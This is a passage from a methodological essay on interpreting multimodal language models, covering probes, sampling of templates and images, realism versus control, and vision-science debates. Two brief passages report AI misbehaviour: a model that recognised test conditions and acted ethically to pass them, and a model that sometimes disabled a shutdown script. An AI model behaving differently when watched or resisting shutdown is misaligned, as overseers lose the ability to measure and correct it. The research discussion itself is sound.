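Hu and colleagues draw finer distinctions between a probe result and a mechanism. They illustrate the difference between information that is present and information that the model uses with a parallel from human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

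A component that affects the answer may also have a different function from the one researchers attribute to it. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, while permanent damage to it causes only a short-lived deficit. Hu and colleagues attribute the sudden disruption to disturbed downstream circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region does. Similarly, when researchers ablate attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate for the loss, and this self-repair varies in size from input to input.

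Self-repair can make it hard to tell whether a finding transfers. If knocking out some layers lowers a model's score by 30 points with one template and 10 with another, the model may depend less on those layers under the second template, or it may depend on them equally but compensate better for their loss. Patching between two images could help distinguish these explanations because it leaves the model's usual pathways intact.

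Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a role by predicting where and when an effect should appear and what should stay the same. Suppose one account is that layers 8–14 bring the text of a bill to the question tokens, and a rival account is that the knockout only disturbs the processing of words. If the first account is right, the knockout should harm answers to "Is this reading an estimate?" but not to "What does 'estimated reading' mean?", which the model can answer without the picture. If the rival account is right, the knockout should harm both. The first account also predicts that replacing the question tokens' vectors after layer 14 with those from another bill will bring that bill's reading into the answer.

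Several components may share a role. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice in which activity in both halves of the brain anticipated a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the end of the delay before the movement. Apparently, either half could restore the other. In a multimodal model with two routes from the image to the answer, researchers could similarly block each route alone and then both together. If blocking either route alone had a small effect but blocking both had a large one, that would suggest the routes can replace each other.

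### Prompts and images as samples

Suppose two researchers want to know whether people spell nouns or verbs better, and in fact there is no difference. One happens to pick easy nouns and the other easy verbs. Each tests many people and finds a statistically significant difference, but they reach opposite conclusions. Repeating either experiment with new people would confirm its false conclusion, because the words would be the same.

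This kind of example goes back to Edmund Coleman in 1964. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) uses it to explain the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which the psychologist Herbert Clark named in 1973. A researcher commits the fallacy by calculating uncertainty as though the chosen words were the only ones of interest, and then drawing a conclusion about words in general.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in text-only tests of GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in random 20-item lists, using 500 lists per condition. Its accuracy was 48.2% when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. The usual margin of error for the first figure is only about 4 points because it accounts only for the choice of lists, whereas the change of wording shifted accuracy by 28 points. Under the original wording, replacing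 "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy to 29.6%.

The same reasoning applies to a layer-wise finding. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of a knockout for every combination of $T$ templates and $I$ images, then takes the average, $\bar D$. If the templates and images are random samples, the variance of that average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TI}$$

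Here $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the effect between templates and $\sigma_i$ is the spread between images. The last term covers variation specific to each template-image pair and random noise. The standard error is the square root of the variance. With the invented values $\sigma_t = 0.10$, $\sigma_i = 0.30$ and $\sigma_e = 0$, the standard error is as follows:

| Templates | Images | Runs of the model | Standard error |
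|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 150,000 | 0.019 |
| 30 | 500 | 15,000 | 0.023 |

With three templates, using ten times as many images makes no visible difference, even though images vary three times as much as templates in this example, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from $\sigma_t^2/3$. Using 30 templates and 500 images takes no more runs than using 3 templates and 5,000 images but reduces the standard error by more than half.

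A researcher who counted only the images as a sample would report a standard error of 0.004 for the first row, about 14 times smaller than the correct 0.058. Even 0.058 understates the uncertainty, because the researcher would have to estimate $\sigma_t$ from just three templates. The 95% interval would typically extend about 25 percentage points either side of the average.

If the spread between categories of image is $\sigma_c$ and the study covers $C$ categories, the variance also includes $\sigma_c^2/C$. In a study of dogs, $C$ is 1, and adding more dogs doesn't make that term smaller. One category isn't enough to estimate $\sigma_c$, so the study's error bars won't include the difference between dogs and bills.

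Participants in brain-imaging studies typically look at a small set of faces, scenes or words. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reanalysed several datasets with a model that treats both the participants and the stimuli as samples. In most datasets, the standard analysis, which treats only the participants as a sample, had inflated the test statistics by 50–200%.

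In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, accounting for that variation reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. More participants made the inflation worse because they increased the standard analysis's statistical confidence without adding stimuli. A study that uses thousands of photographs but only three templates has the same imbalance.

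False positives can become common under these conditions. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* used simulated language experiments to show that, in extreme cases, two standard tests could produce false positives at at least ten times the intended rate, such as 50% or more instead of 5%.

In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni extends the argument beyond words and pictures. He argues that psychologists usually treat participants as a sample but seldom treat stimuli, tasks or research sites that way, although they clearly mean to generalise over these too. Their sweeping verbal conclusions therefore have little connection to what their statistics measure. For interpretability, the neglected samples would also include the task and the model.

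*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) doesn't require researchers to draw templates at random from everything people could type, as long as they could have chosen other stimuli. This is a reasonable rule for choosing a statistical model. But 30 templates by one author will probably resemble each other more than questions from 30 users do, so the estimate of $\sigma_t$ will be too low. The interval then covers other templates that author might have written, which may not include "why is this so much?"

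Using real requests can avoid the shortage of templates. Westfall and colleagues point out that the standard analysis becomes correct if every participant sees a different set of stimuli. Likewise, if 5,000 users each send their own photograph with their own question, the wording varies as much as the images do. With the invented values above, the standard error would be about 0.004 after only 5,000 runs. But a researcher can't tell whether the wording or the image caused a difference between two requests. People also choose their words to suit their pictures, so the samples of wordings and images aren't independent.

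### When the mix of inputs changes

An average effect depends on the mixture of inputs as well as on the model. Suppose a knockout lowers a model's score by 40 points on yes/no questions and 10 points on open ones. In a test set with 90% yes/no questions, the average loss is $0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 10 = 37$ points. If only 20% of users' questions are yes/no, the average loss on their questions is $0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 10 = 16$ points for the same model.

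This calculation is called reweighting. In general, if $D_c$ is the effect for inputs of kind $c$ and $q_c$ is that kind's share of the new mix, the new average is

$$D_{\text{new}} = \sum_c q_c D_c$$

Researchers can make a finding more useful by reporting the effect and the number of examples for each kind of input. Others can then weight the effects by how common each kind is in their own data, which they can't do with a single average of 37 points.

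If the study never included open questions, $D_c$ is unknown for 80% of the new mix, and reweighting can't fill that gap. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of open questions correctly and the knockout doesn't raise that accuracy. The loss on those questions could be anywhere from 0 to 80 points, so the new average loss could be anywhere from 8 to 72 points.

Having a few examples of a neglected kind of question isn't much better than having none. Suppose a test has 900 yes/no questions and 100 open ones, and the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 50 points. The standard error of the average is 1.6 points. It rises to 4.0 points if the average is reweighted so that the 100 open questions count for 80% of it.

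The method also assumes that an effect stays the same within each kind of input. The effect might differ if, for example, the open questions in a laboratory set are about clear photographs and users' open questions are about blurred ones. Researchers can divide the inputs more finely, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of wording, six kinds of image and four tasks make 120 combinations, and many of these will be rare in any dataset. To estimate the effect for untested combinations, researchers would have to assume that the effects of wording, image and task add up, which they can check only on combinations they have tested.

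Transportability is a branch of causal inference that studies when an effect measured in one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues propose testing whether its conditions can predict which prompts a model edit will generalise to, before anyone makes the edit. This is still a research question, so it can't replace measurements on the new inputs.

### Tests in rising order of strength

The tests below begin with simple checks on a probe and end with a practical use of the finding. Passing a later test doesn't make up for skipping an earlier one. Hu and colleagues advise returning to their questions as results come in. The same applies to these tests, because researchers often need to go back to a simpler test when a finding fails a later one.

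**Held-out templates and image categories.** Researchers set aside whole templates before they fit a probe or look for a circuit, then test on those templates. If they split the prompts at random instead, the same templates would appear in both the fitting and test sets. They also need to set aside whole categories of image, such as all the documents, rather than some images from each category.

Changing the prompt templates and the images separately helps show why a probe fails. If it works on new images with old templates but fails on old images with new templates, the new wording caused the failure. If it works in both cases but fails when both change, the effects of wording and image are not additive. Failure in any of these tests means either that the original finding was stated too broadly or that the probe is not a valid measure on the new inputs. Success extends the finding to templates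 and image categories similar to the held-out ones.

**Refitted probes.** If a probe fails on new inputs, researchers can refit it on those inputs to check whether the information is still there in a different form, as with the shifted beagles and poodles. If the refitted probe also fails, the layer may have lost the information or may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the refitted probe succeeds, the result supports only the claim that the information is present.

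A new probe can also succeed by learning something irrelevant. Suppose a researcher has bills in 40 layouts, and most layouts appear with only one kind of reading. A probe could memorise the usual reading for each layout. To check for this, the researcher gives each layout a random label, A or B, and trains a second probe to predict these control labels on new bills in the same layouts. Because the labels are random, the readings cannot help the second probe predict them.

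If the original probe scores 95% and the control probe scores 93%, memorising layouts could explain nearly all of the original success. If the control probe scores 55%, that explanation is much weaker. Joshi and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on such control tasks as one reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that the model uses the probed information. A low control score doesn't prove that the model uses it either, since it rules out only one explanation for a high probe score.

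Some layer-wise patterns might come from the question alone. If most bills in a test set have estimated meter readings, the model could favour "estimated" from the middle layers onwards without using the image. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement with no image and with a picture of an unrelated bill. The two controls are more informative together, because removing the image changes the length of the input, while an unrelated bill keeps the length the same but may suggest a wrong answer.

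If the same pattern appears in all three runs, it can't be evidence that those layers process this image. A partial difference is harder to interpret. If a model scores 70% with the right bill and 55% with no image, it can get many answers right without visual evidence, so an average over all its correct answers will mix guesses with answers read from the bill. Researchers can separately analyze the questions whose answers depend on the image.

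**Interventions during free generation.** Researchers intervene while the model writes as it normally would. For the claim about layers 8–14, they could block attention to the image at those layers as the model explains the bill, then judge whether the explanation still gives the right reading. They should compare the result with blocking attention to the image at seven other layers, and with blocking it at layers 8–14 at other points in the answer.

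Researchers also need several normal answers to each request. If the model samples its words, two runs without the intervention may differ, and the intervention has to change the answer by more than those runs differ from each other. If blocking access to the image does no harm, the model may only be relying on what it has already written, as with removing image tokens partway through an answer. Blocking access to both the image and what the model wrote about it would test this.

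### Predicting the layers in advance

Testing a probe at each layer of a 32-layer model gives a researcher 32 chances to find a good result. Suppose every probe is only guessing between two options on a test set of 100 pictures. Each layer's score will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 32 would be about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the best layer's score is still too high when measured on the same data used to choose that layer.

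*The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* describes a related problem in psychology. Researchers choose which words or pictures to include, and with enough freedom in these choices, even an impossible result can become statistically significant. An interpretability researcher may also be able to choose the layer, token position, kind of ablation and threshold.

Researchers should choose the layer on one dataset and report its score on another. To test transfer, the second dataset should contain new prompt templates and new kinds of image. If the first dataset asked one question about images of dogs, asking the same question about new dog images would only correct for the layer having scored well by chance. Researchers should also specify the expected direction and size of the effect before they look at the results.

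In the stronger version of the test, researchers write down which layers should matter, then draw requests at random from a record of actual use. They keep requests with vague wording or poor photos. They also keep requests that the model gets wrong, since removing them would repeat the filtering that made the original experiment easy to interpret.

A prediction has to be narrow enough to fail. Many studies have already found large effects in the middle layers, so a prediction of where the effect peaks should be compared with a simple guess such as "the middle third". A detailed theory that predicts no better than this guess adds little to what we know about where the effect occurs. Assuming that the peak is equally likely at every layer would make a correct prediction look too impressive. In a 32-layer model, a prediction of layers 8–14 would then succeed by luck 22% of the time, and in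 three such models in a row about 1% of the time.

If a finding passes the earlier tests but fails on real requests, those requests differ in some way from every condition the researchers tried. The researchers can look for the difference by changing one thing at a time, such as rewriting vague questions or replacing blurred photographs with clear ones. The failure may also be limited to part of the sample. A finding that holds for photographs of objects but not for documents is still useful if the researchers report both results.

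### A use that depends on the finding

The most demanding test is to build something that should work only if the finding is true. Suppose the finding is that a model misreads bills because layers 8–14 don't pass on small print. A researcher could train only those seven layers on examples of small print, then test the model on bills from new suppliers. As a control, they would give seven other layers the same training.

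If training either set of layers helps equally, the improvement doesn't support the claim about layers 8–14 and may only show that extra training on small print is useful. If only training layers 8–14 helps, and results on questions that need no image stay the same, that supports the claim, because the competing explanations don't predict it. In Palacios and colleagues' experiments, training only the outer half of one model's layers gave nearly the full benefit, so the difference may be small.

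Another possible use is a warning system that alerts the user when a probe at layer 12 detects that the figure is an estimate but the written explanation describes it as an actual reading. An evaluation should compare this system with a method that doesn't look inside the model, such as asking the same question twice. It also has to include new kinds of bill, because a probe that relies on suppliers' logos could do well until a new supplier appears.

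Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail in the setting of interest. They are responding to the pragmatic view, which judges interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks.

A successful application supports a finding more strongly than a failed one counts against it, because an application can fail even when the finding holds. The layers may do what the researcher thinks, but there may be too few training examples, the effect may be too small to matter, or the probe may respond too late to help. Repeating the original intervention on the new bills would show whether the finding failed to transfer or the problem lay in the application.

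## How much experimental control should be given up for realism?

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature of the input and keep everything else the same, so they know what caused any difference in the output. In a realistic experiment, they use inputs like the ones their conclusion is about. Many features of those inputs vary together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference.

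An example with invented numbers shows how each approach can mislead. A researcher blocks attention to the image at certain layers and measures the loss of accuracy, $L$, in percentage points. The loss depends on whether the print in the photograph is small ($a = 1$) or large ($a = 0$), and on whether the background is cluttered ($b = 1$) or plain ($b = 0$):

$$L = 10 + 5a + 20b + 10ab$$

Small print raises the loss from 10 to 15 points on plain backgrounds and from 30 to 45 on cluttered ones. A controlled study that used only plain backgrounds would find an effect of 5 points, which is too low for the cluttered photographs that users take, where the effect is 15. If users' photographs of small print are always cluttered and their photographs of large print are always plain, comparing the two groups gives a difference of 35 points, which is too high because it includes the effect of the clutter.

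Testing all four combinations would separate the effects, but the researcher would have to stage photographs that users never take.

Researchers can still control an intervention when they don't control the input, because they can run the model on the same messy, real request with and without the intervention. They mainly lose the ability to explain why the intervention harms one answer more than another. Neuroscientists lose more than interpretability researchers do when they use realistic inputs, because they can't return a brain to exactly the same state for a second run.

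### One question, three kinds of picture

The question "Does the model read the image before it answers?" calls for a different comparison with each kind of material.

| Material | What the researcher compares | What could explain a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | A red square and a blue square, with the same question about colour | The colour |
| Edited photographs | A photograph of a red strawberry and a copy in which the strawberry is blue | The colour, or traces of the editing |
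| Real requests | Explanations of a user's bill with the image available throughout, and with the image deleted once the model has processed the prompt | Any detail that the model had not yet collected from the image |

If changing the square from red to blue changes the model's answer from "red" to "blue", the model must have used the picture. But the answer is a single word, so the model has no chance to read the colour later, and the word "before" adds nothing to the question. Prior knowledge also gives the model little reason to guess a particular colour for a square, but it does suggest that a strawberry is red. A model that answers "red" for both a red and a blue strawberry may be repeating what it learned in training. However, a blue strawberry is unusual, and the model may handle ordinary photographs differently.

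The model could read the bill's total before it starts writing and return to the image for the meter reading 200 words later. If deleting the image doesn't make the explanation worse, the model had already extracted the information it needed. A worse explanation shows that the model still needed the image, but not which detail it needed. Someone also has to judge whether the explanation got worse, because the user didn't supply a correct answer to check it against.

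Tests on simple images can still correctly predict how a model processes realistic ones. In Salazar and colleagues' patching experiments, object recognition used the same main route with coloured shapes as with photographs.

### Brunswik's representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik made an early and methodical case for realism. *Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) recounts his objection, which Yarkoni shares, that psychologists sampled people but generally not stimuli and tasks. Brunswik also criticised what he called systematic design, in which a researcher picks a few variables and manipulates them artificially. He thought this often failed to isolate the variables and created relationships between them that don't occur in nature.

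Brunswik's alternative was representative design, in which researchers sample situations so that the variables keep their natural distribution and correlations. He described situations in an environment as "analogous to individuals in a population".

For electricity bills, this means collecting bills as they reach users. If one supplier issues most of the estimated readings, the sample should preserve that. In a systematic design, the researcher would print both kinds of reading under every supplier's logo. That would show whether the model relies on the logo, but some of the bills would be unlike any a supplier has issued. Using many templates and images makes an average more precise but doesn't make the sample representative in Brunswik's sense.

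Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity". Today it usually means the degree to which an experiment's materials and tasks resemble the conditions its conclusion is about. Brunswik used it more narrowly for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a fact about the environment. If a supplier's logo correlated at 0.8 with estimated readings, its ecological validity as a cue to them would be 0.8.

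Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace how the meaning of "ecological validity" changed and argue that the modern term is too vague. Researchers often use it to dismiss an experiment without saying how they judged it. The paper compares this with a late nineteenth-century dispute over experiments on cats. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and found that they escaped faster after several trials. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures couldn't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying a concrete problem with them.

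Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the setting they want to generalise to. For example, they would replace "real-world social attention" with where people look while baking a cake together. "Realistic multimodal reasoning" is similarly broad, since it covers both a student's question about a graph and a tenant's question about a bill. A researcher could sample from a more specific setting, such as adults asking on their phones about their own household bills.

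They also question whether laboratory material is simple. Vision scientists often use Gabor patches, which are blurred stripes that a short formula describes exactly, but someone lying in a scanner may find them stranger than a photograph of zebras. Isolated squares on white backgrounds may likewise be unusual inputs for a multimodal model trained on far more photographs than such squares.

### The dispute over natural images in vision science

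In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published opposing articles on whether vision scientists should use natural images. Felsen and Dan (2005) argued for them in *A natural approach to studying vision*. They reasoned that researchers can't understand how neural circuits process what an animal sees in its natural environment without knowing how neurons respond under those conditions, and that most of the field's ideas came from simple stimuli.

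*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues that researchers should build models with artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones. Its evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. In the older standard model, a V1 neuron responds strongly when the image resembles a filter, such as a bar at a certain angle. Researchers later found that the response also depends on contrast, on what the neuron has recently responded to, and on patterns outside the area it normally responds to. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers discovered all of these effects with stimuli such as bars and striped patterns called gratings, not with natural images.

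Rust and Movshon's main objection to natural images is that the features in them are correlated. If a neuron fires when an animal sees a tree trunk, it may be responding to the vertical edge, the texture of the bark or the change in brightness, which occur together. Researchers can try to remove the effect of these correlations mathematically, but for an unfamiliar system they have to assume something about the computation they are trying to discover. Rust and Movshon add that when a model fails on natural images, the failure doesn't show what the model is missing. Finding the missing part requires stimuli that test one possibility at a time.

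They go further and say that nobody has shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the newer standard model fails to capture. But they also acknowledge that researchers couldn't yet fit the whole model to an individual neuron, so nobody could have tested it properly on natural images. The lack of a known failure is therefore weak evidence that the model works.

In mice, a visual cell's response to simple patterns does not always predict its response to natural scenes. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* describes a large survey of the mouse visual system, which found many cells that responded strongly to one class of stimuli, such as moving gratings, but not at all to another, such as natural scenes.

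The same review describes an experiment by Dyballa and colleagues, who showed mice videos that imitated the view while running through grass. V1 neurons responded to detail as fine as about 1.5 cycles per degree of the visual field, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe. Traditional estimates of mouse acuity, measured with gratings, were about 0.5 cycles per degree. The experiment shows that an artificial stimulus can fail to evoke a response if it lacks the relevant natural features. It doesn't show that researchers need to use unaltered natural scenes, because Dyballa and colleagues designed their videos.

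*Context Matters* reports a related result from macaque monkeys. The stimulus accounted for a median of 10% of the variation in V1 neurons' firing for gratings and 7% for moving bars, but only 3% for films of natural scenes. The researchers calculated each figure separately, so they weren't testing whether responses to gratings predict responses to scenes. But someone with only the grating results would have overestimated how much of a neuron's activity the stimulus explains in more natural conditions.

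Artificial patterns can also reveal mechanisms that matter in natural vision. Standard models of the retina assume that neurons add up light linearly across the area they respond to, but gratings often reveal nonlinear processing. Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, found that this nonlinearity helps explain why cells in the mouse retina differ so much from one another in their responses to natural images. Rust and Movshon recommend combining the two kinds of stimuli in this way, using gratings to identify a mechanism and natural images to test whether it matters.

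Nastase and colleagues accept controlled experiments for testing hypotheses but object to using them as the main source of hypotheses. If each experiment grows out of the last, researchers may learn more and more about a task that has little to do with ordinary behaviour. In laboratory tests of working memory, for instance, people hold an item in mind for a short time. But a reader following a story combines each new word with everything that came before, so storing information and processing it may not be separate activities. Studying one-word answers could similarly mislead interpretability researchers, because a model that writes out a page of reasoning can store a fact in the text.

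Nastase and colleagues also appeal to machine learning. Developers trained successful face-recognition networks on photographs with varied lighting, expressions and head angles, and a network trained only on tightly controlled photographs would fail on more varied ones. This is a good argument for using varied data to build a system that works, but a weaker one for using it to explain how a system works. Developers trained multimodal models on varied data too, and researchers still have to find out how those models work.

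### Judging interpretability by useful tasks

Interpretability researchers disagree about a similar choice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team members now start from a practical goal and choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal.

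One of their examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model often recognised that it was in a test and chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The example doesn't involve images, but it adds a reason to care about realism, because an artificial prompt may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure if the model can tell it from a real request.

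Nanda and colleagues adopted proxy tasks partly because of their work on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The team spent much of 2024 on these networks and judged progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the activations. In hindsight, they say, they learned little from better scores about what the method was good for, and more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but this turned out to be mostly false.

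They also think very small models such as GPT-2 small are too far from current systems to be a good default for research, because a finding may be a quirk of the model. Many of the text-only circuit results on rewording come from GPT-2 small, which is another reason not to assume their failure rates apply to current multimodal models.

Joshi and colleagues reply that such success has to rule out rival explanations. Otherwise, they argue, the pragmatic approach assumes the generalisation it was supposed to establish. They list methods that worked at first and then failed, including edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when researchers paraphrased the prompt.

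Both sides use the failure of sparse-autoencoder probes as evidence. Nanda and colleagues think it shows the value of a practical test, which exposed a weakness that the reconstruction scores had not revealed. Joshi and colleagues say that the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over to new inputs, and that researchers could have predicted the failure by checking whether it had.

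Nanda and colleagues disagree with Joshi and colleagues less than it first appears. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy task could diverge from the goal and what happens on different data. These checks can rule out rival explanations, as Joshi and colleagues require. Nanda and colleagues also count a falsifiable prediction about a model's internals as a proxy task, so their approach doesn't exclude work on understanding.

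Researchers can't rule out every rival explanation, because a critic can always invent another. But if they name the setting where the finding should hold, as Holleman and colleagues recommend, they only need to rule out the explanations that matter there. For example, a probe that detects estimated readings on bills from three suppliers might be relying on the suppliers' logos. If people will use the probe on other suppliers' bills, researchers need to rule out that explanation, and could start by testing the probe on bills from a fourth supplier. If people will use it only on the original three suppliers' bills, relying on logos may be harmless as long as those suppliers keep their designs and practices.

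### Designs between the extremes

Researchers can sometimes add realism without giving up control. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* points to tightly controlled experiments that include context or vary it deliberately. Several experimental designs for multimodal models do something similar, each with a different drawback.

Researchers can make a minimal edit to a real photograph, such as changing "estimated" to "actual" on a user's bill. The two versions differ in one respect, like other matched image pairs, but their creases, shadow and layout come from real use. However, the edit may leave visible traces. It can also make the document inconsistent if another line still refers to an estimated reading, and the change is no longer minimal once the researcher edits that line too. Some properties, such as whether a bill is confusing, can't be changed by editing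 a single place.

Researchers can also construct images that keep selected natural properties. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* describes synthetic textures that share many statistical properties with natural ones, paired with noise that keeps only the average orientation and fineness of detail. On average, neurons in visual area V1 fire equally for both, while neurons in the next area, V2, fire more for the naturalistic textures. The pairs therefore isolate a kind of natural structure that gratings lack. For a multimodal model, an equivalent might be a bill whose words are replaced with meaningless ones in the same font and layout. Researchers using this method risk leaving out a property they didn't realize mattered.

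Computer graphics give even more control. The Vision Sciences Society's symposium announcement *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* notes that researchers can now generate images that look like real photographs and vary their properties exactly. A researcher could render one bill on a kitchen table and change the lighting, tilt and distance separately. But the researcher still has to choose the table, the clutter and the range of angles, and these may not match what users photograph.

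Researchers can reword a user's real question and ask both versions about the same photograph, so that differences between photographs don't affect the comparison. But clarifying a vague question usually adds information, as Choi and colleagues' rewrite of the question about the ceiling hook did. Researchers could instead change only the tone or word order and leave the question vague, which tests less but gives a cleaner comparison.

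A researcher can leave the requests untouched and record their features, such as the length of the question, the size of the print and the amount of clutter. A statistical model then estimates the effect of each feature while accounting for the others. As Nastase and colleagues note, natural sampling makes an experiment more like observational research, with correlated variables and few examples of rare events. In a linear model, if the other recorded features together have a correlation of $r$ with the feature of interest, the number of requests needed for a given precision grows by a factor of

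$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

At $r = 0.5$, the researcher needs a third more requests than with uncorrelated features. At $r = 0.9$, the researcher needs 5.3 times as many, and at $r = 0.99$ about 50 times as many. If small print and clutter always occur together, no number of requests can separate their effects. A larger sample also doesn't help with a feature that nobody recorded.

Finally, researchers can look for a pattern in real use and then isolate it in the laboratory. Holleman and colleagues mention cognitive ethology, in which researchers observe everyday behaviour before they design an experiment. Nanda and colleagues give an example with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the setting was artificial. They told the model that it would shut down before it finished a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. They read its chain of thought and suspected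 that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The same sequence could work for questions about images. A researcher might read several hundred conversations, notice that a model often reports the previous meter reading on a bill as the current one, and then make pairs of bills that differ only in the order of the two readings. Grouping requests by the mechanism the model seems to use, as Rai and colleagues did with text prompts, could suggest other patterns. The researcher would also need a second set of conversations to check that the pattern didn't appear in the first set by chance.

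### Collections of real conversations about images

VisionArena, a public collection of 230,000 conversations gathered by Chou and colleagues, provides material for these designs. Researchers can run its photographs and questions through an open model and study the model's layers.

The conversations come from a platform for comparing models, so the collection leaves out people who only use an assistant in a phone app and probably includes too many people who are curious about AI. Users may also be less willing to upload a bill with their name and address, or a photograph of a rash, to a public platform than to a private assistant. The collection averages about 1,700 conversations for each of its 138 languages, but the split is unlikely to be even, so some languages may have too few to analyze separately.

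Replaying a conversation on another model also becomes difficult after the first turn, because the user's second question responds to what the original model wrote. If the new model answers differently, the second question may no longer make sense. If the researcher inserts the original answer instead, the new model continues from reasoning it didn't produce. First questions are therefore the easiest to reuse, but a study that uses only them misses how people clarify what they want.

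Choi and colleagues' much smaller Korean collection is better suited to studying vagueness because it pairs vague questions with explicit rewrites. It leaves out easy questions, so it can't show how a model behaves on a typical request. A researcher could look for a pattern in VisionArena, then use the paired questions to test whether vagueness contributes to it.

### Choosing a design for a purpose

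Unedited requests are the best starting point for discovery, because a researcher can't design a test for a behaviour nobody has noticed. Rust and Movshon agree with Nastase and colleagues here more than the two papers' titles suggest, accepting that natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry. That description fits the layers of a multimodal model explaining a document better than it fits V1.

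Explaining a pattern takes more control than finding it. Once a pattern has appeared in real requests, researchers can use minimal edits and rewordings to identify which feature causes it. They can also use plain shapes if the effect still occurs with them. If it disappears, they can add back clutter, small print and prior knowledge one at a time. Starting from a real pattern also makes researchers less likely to explain in detail an effect that occurs only in simple images, such as coloured squares.

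Deciding whether people can rely on a system requires testing it on a random sample of requests from the setting where they will use it, with the difficult ones left in. If a warning system makes no serious error on $n$ such requests, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its rate of serious errors is about $3/n$, or 0.1% for 3,000 requests. This calculation requires no theory of how the system works, which supports the pragmatic view, but it applies only while the requests keep coming from the same source. If a new supplier starts issuing bills, the old sample doesn't show whether the system will still work on them. Knowing that the system uses the words next to the meter reading, and not the logo, would give a reason to expect that it will.
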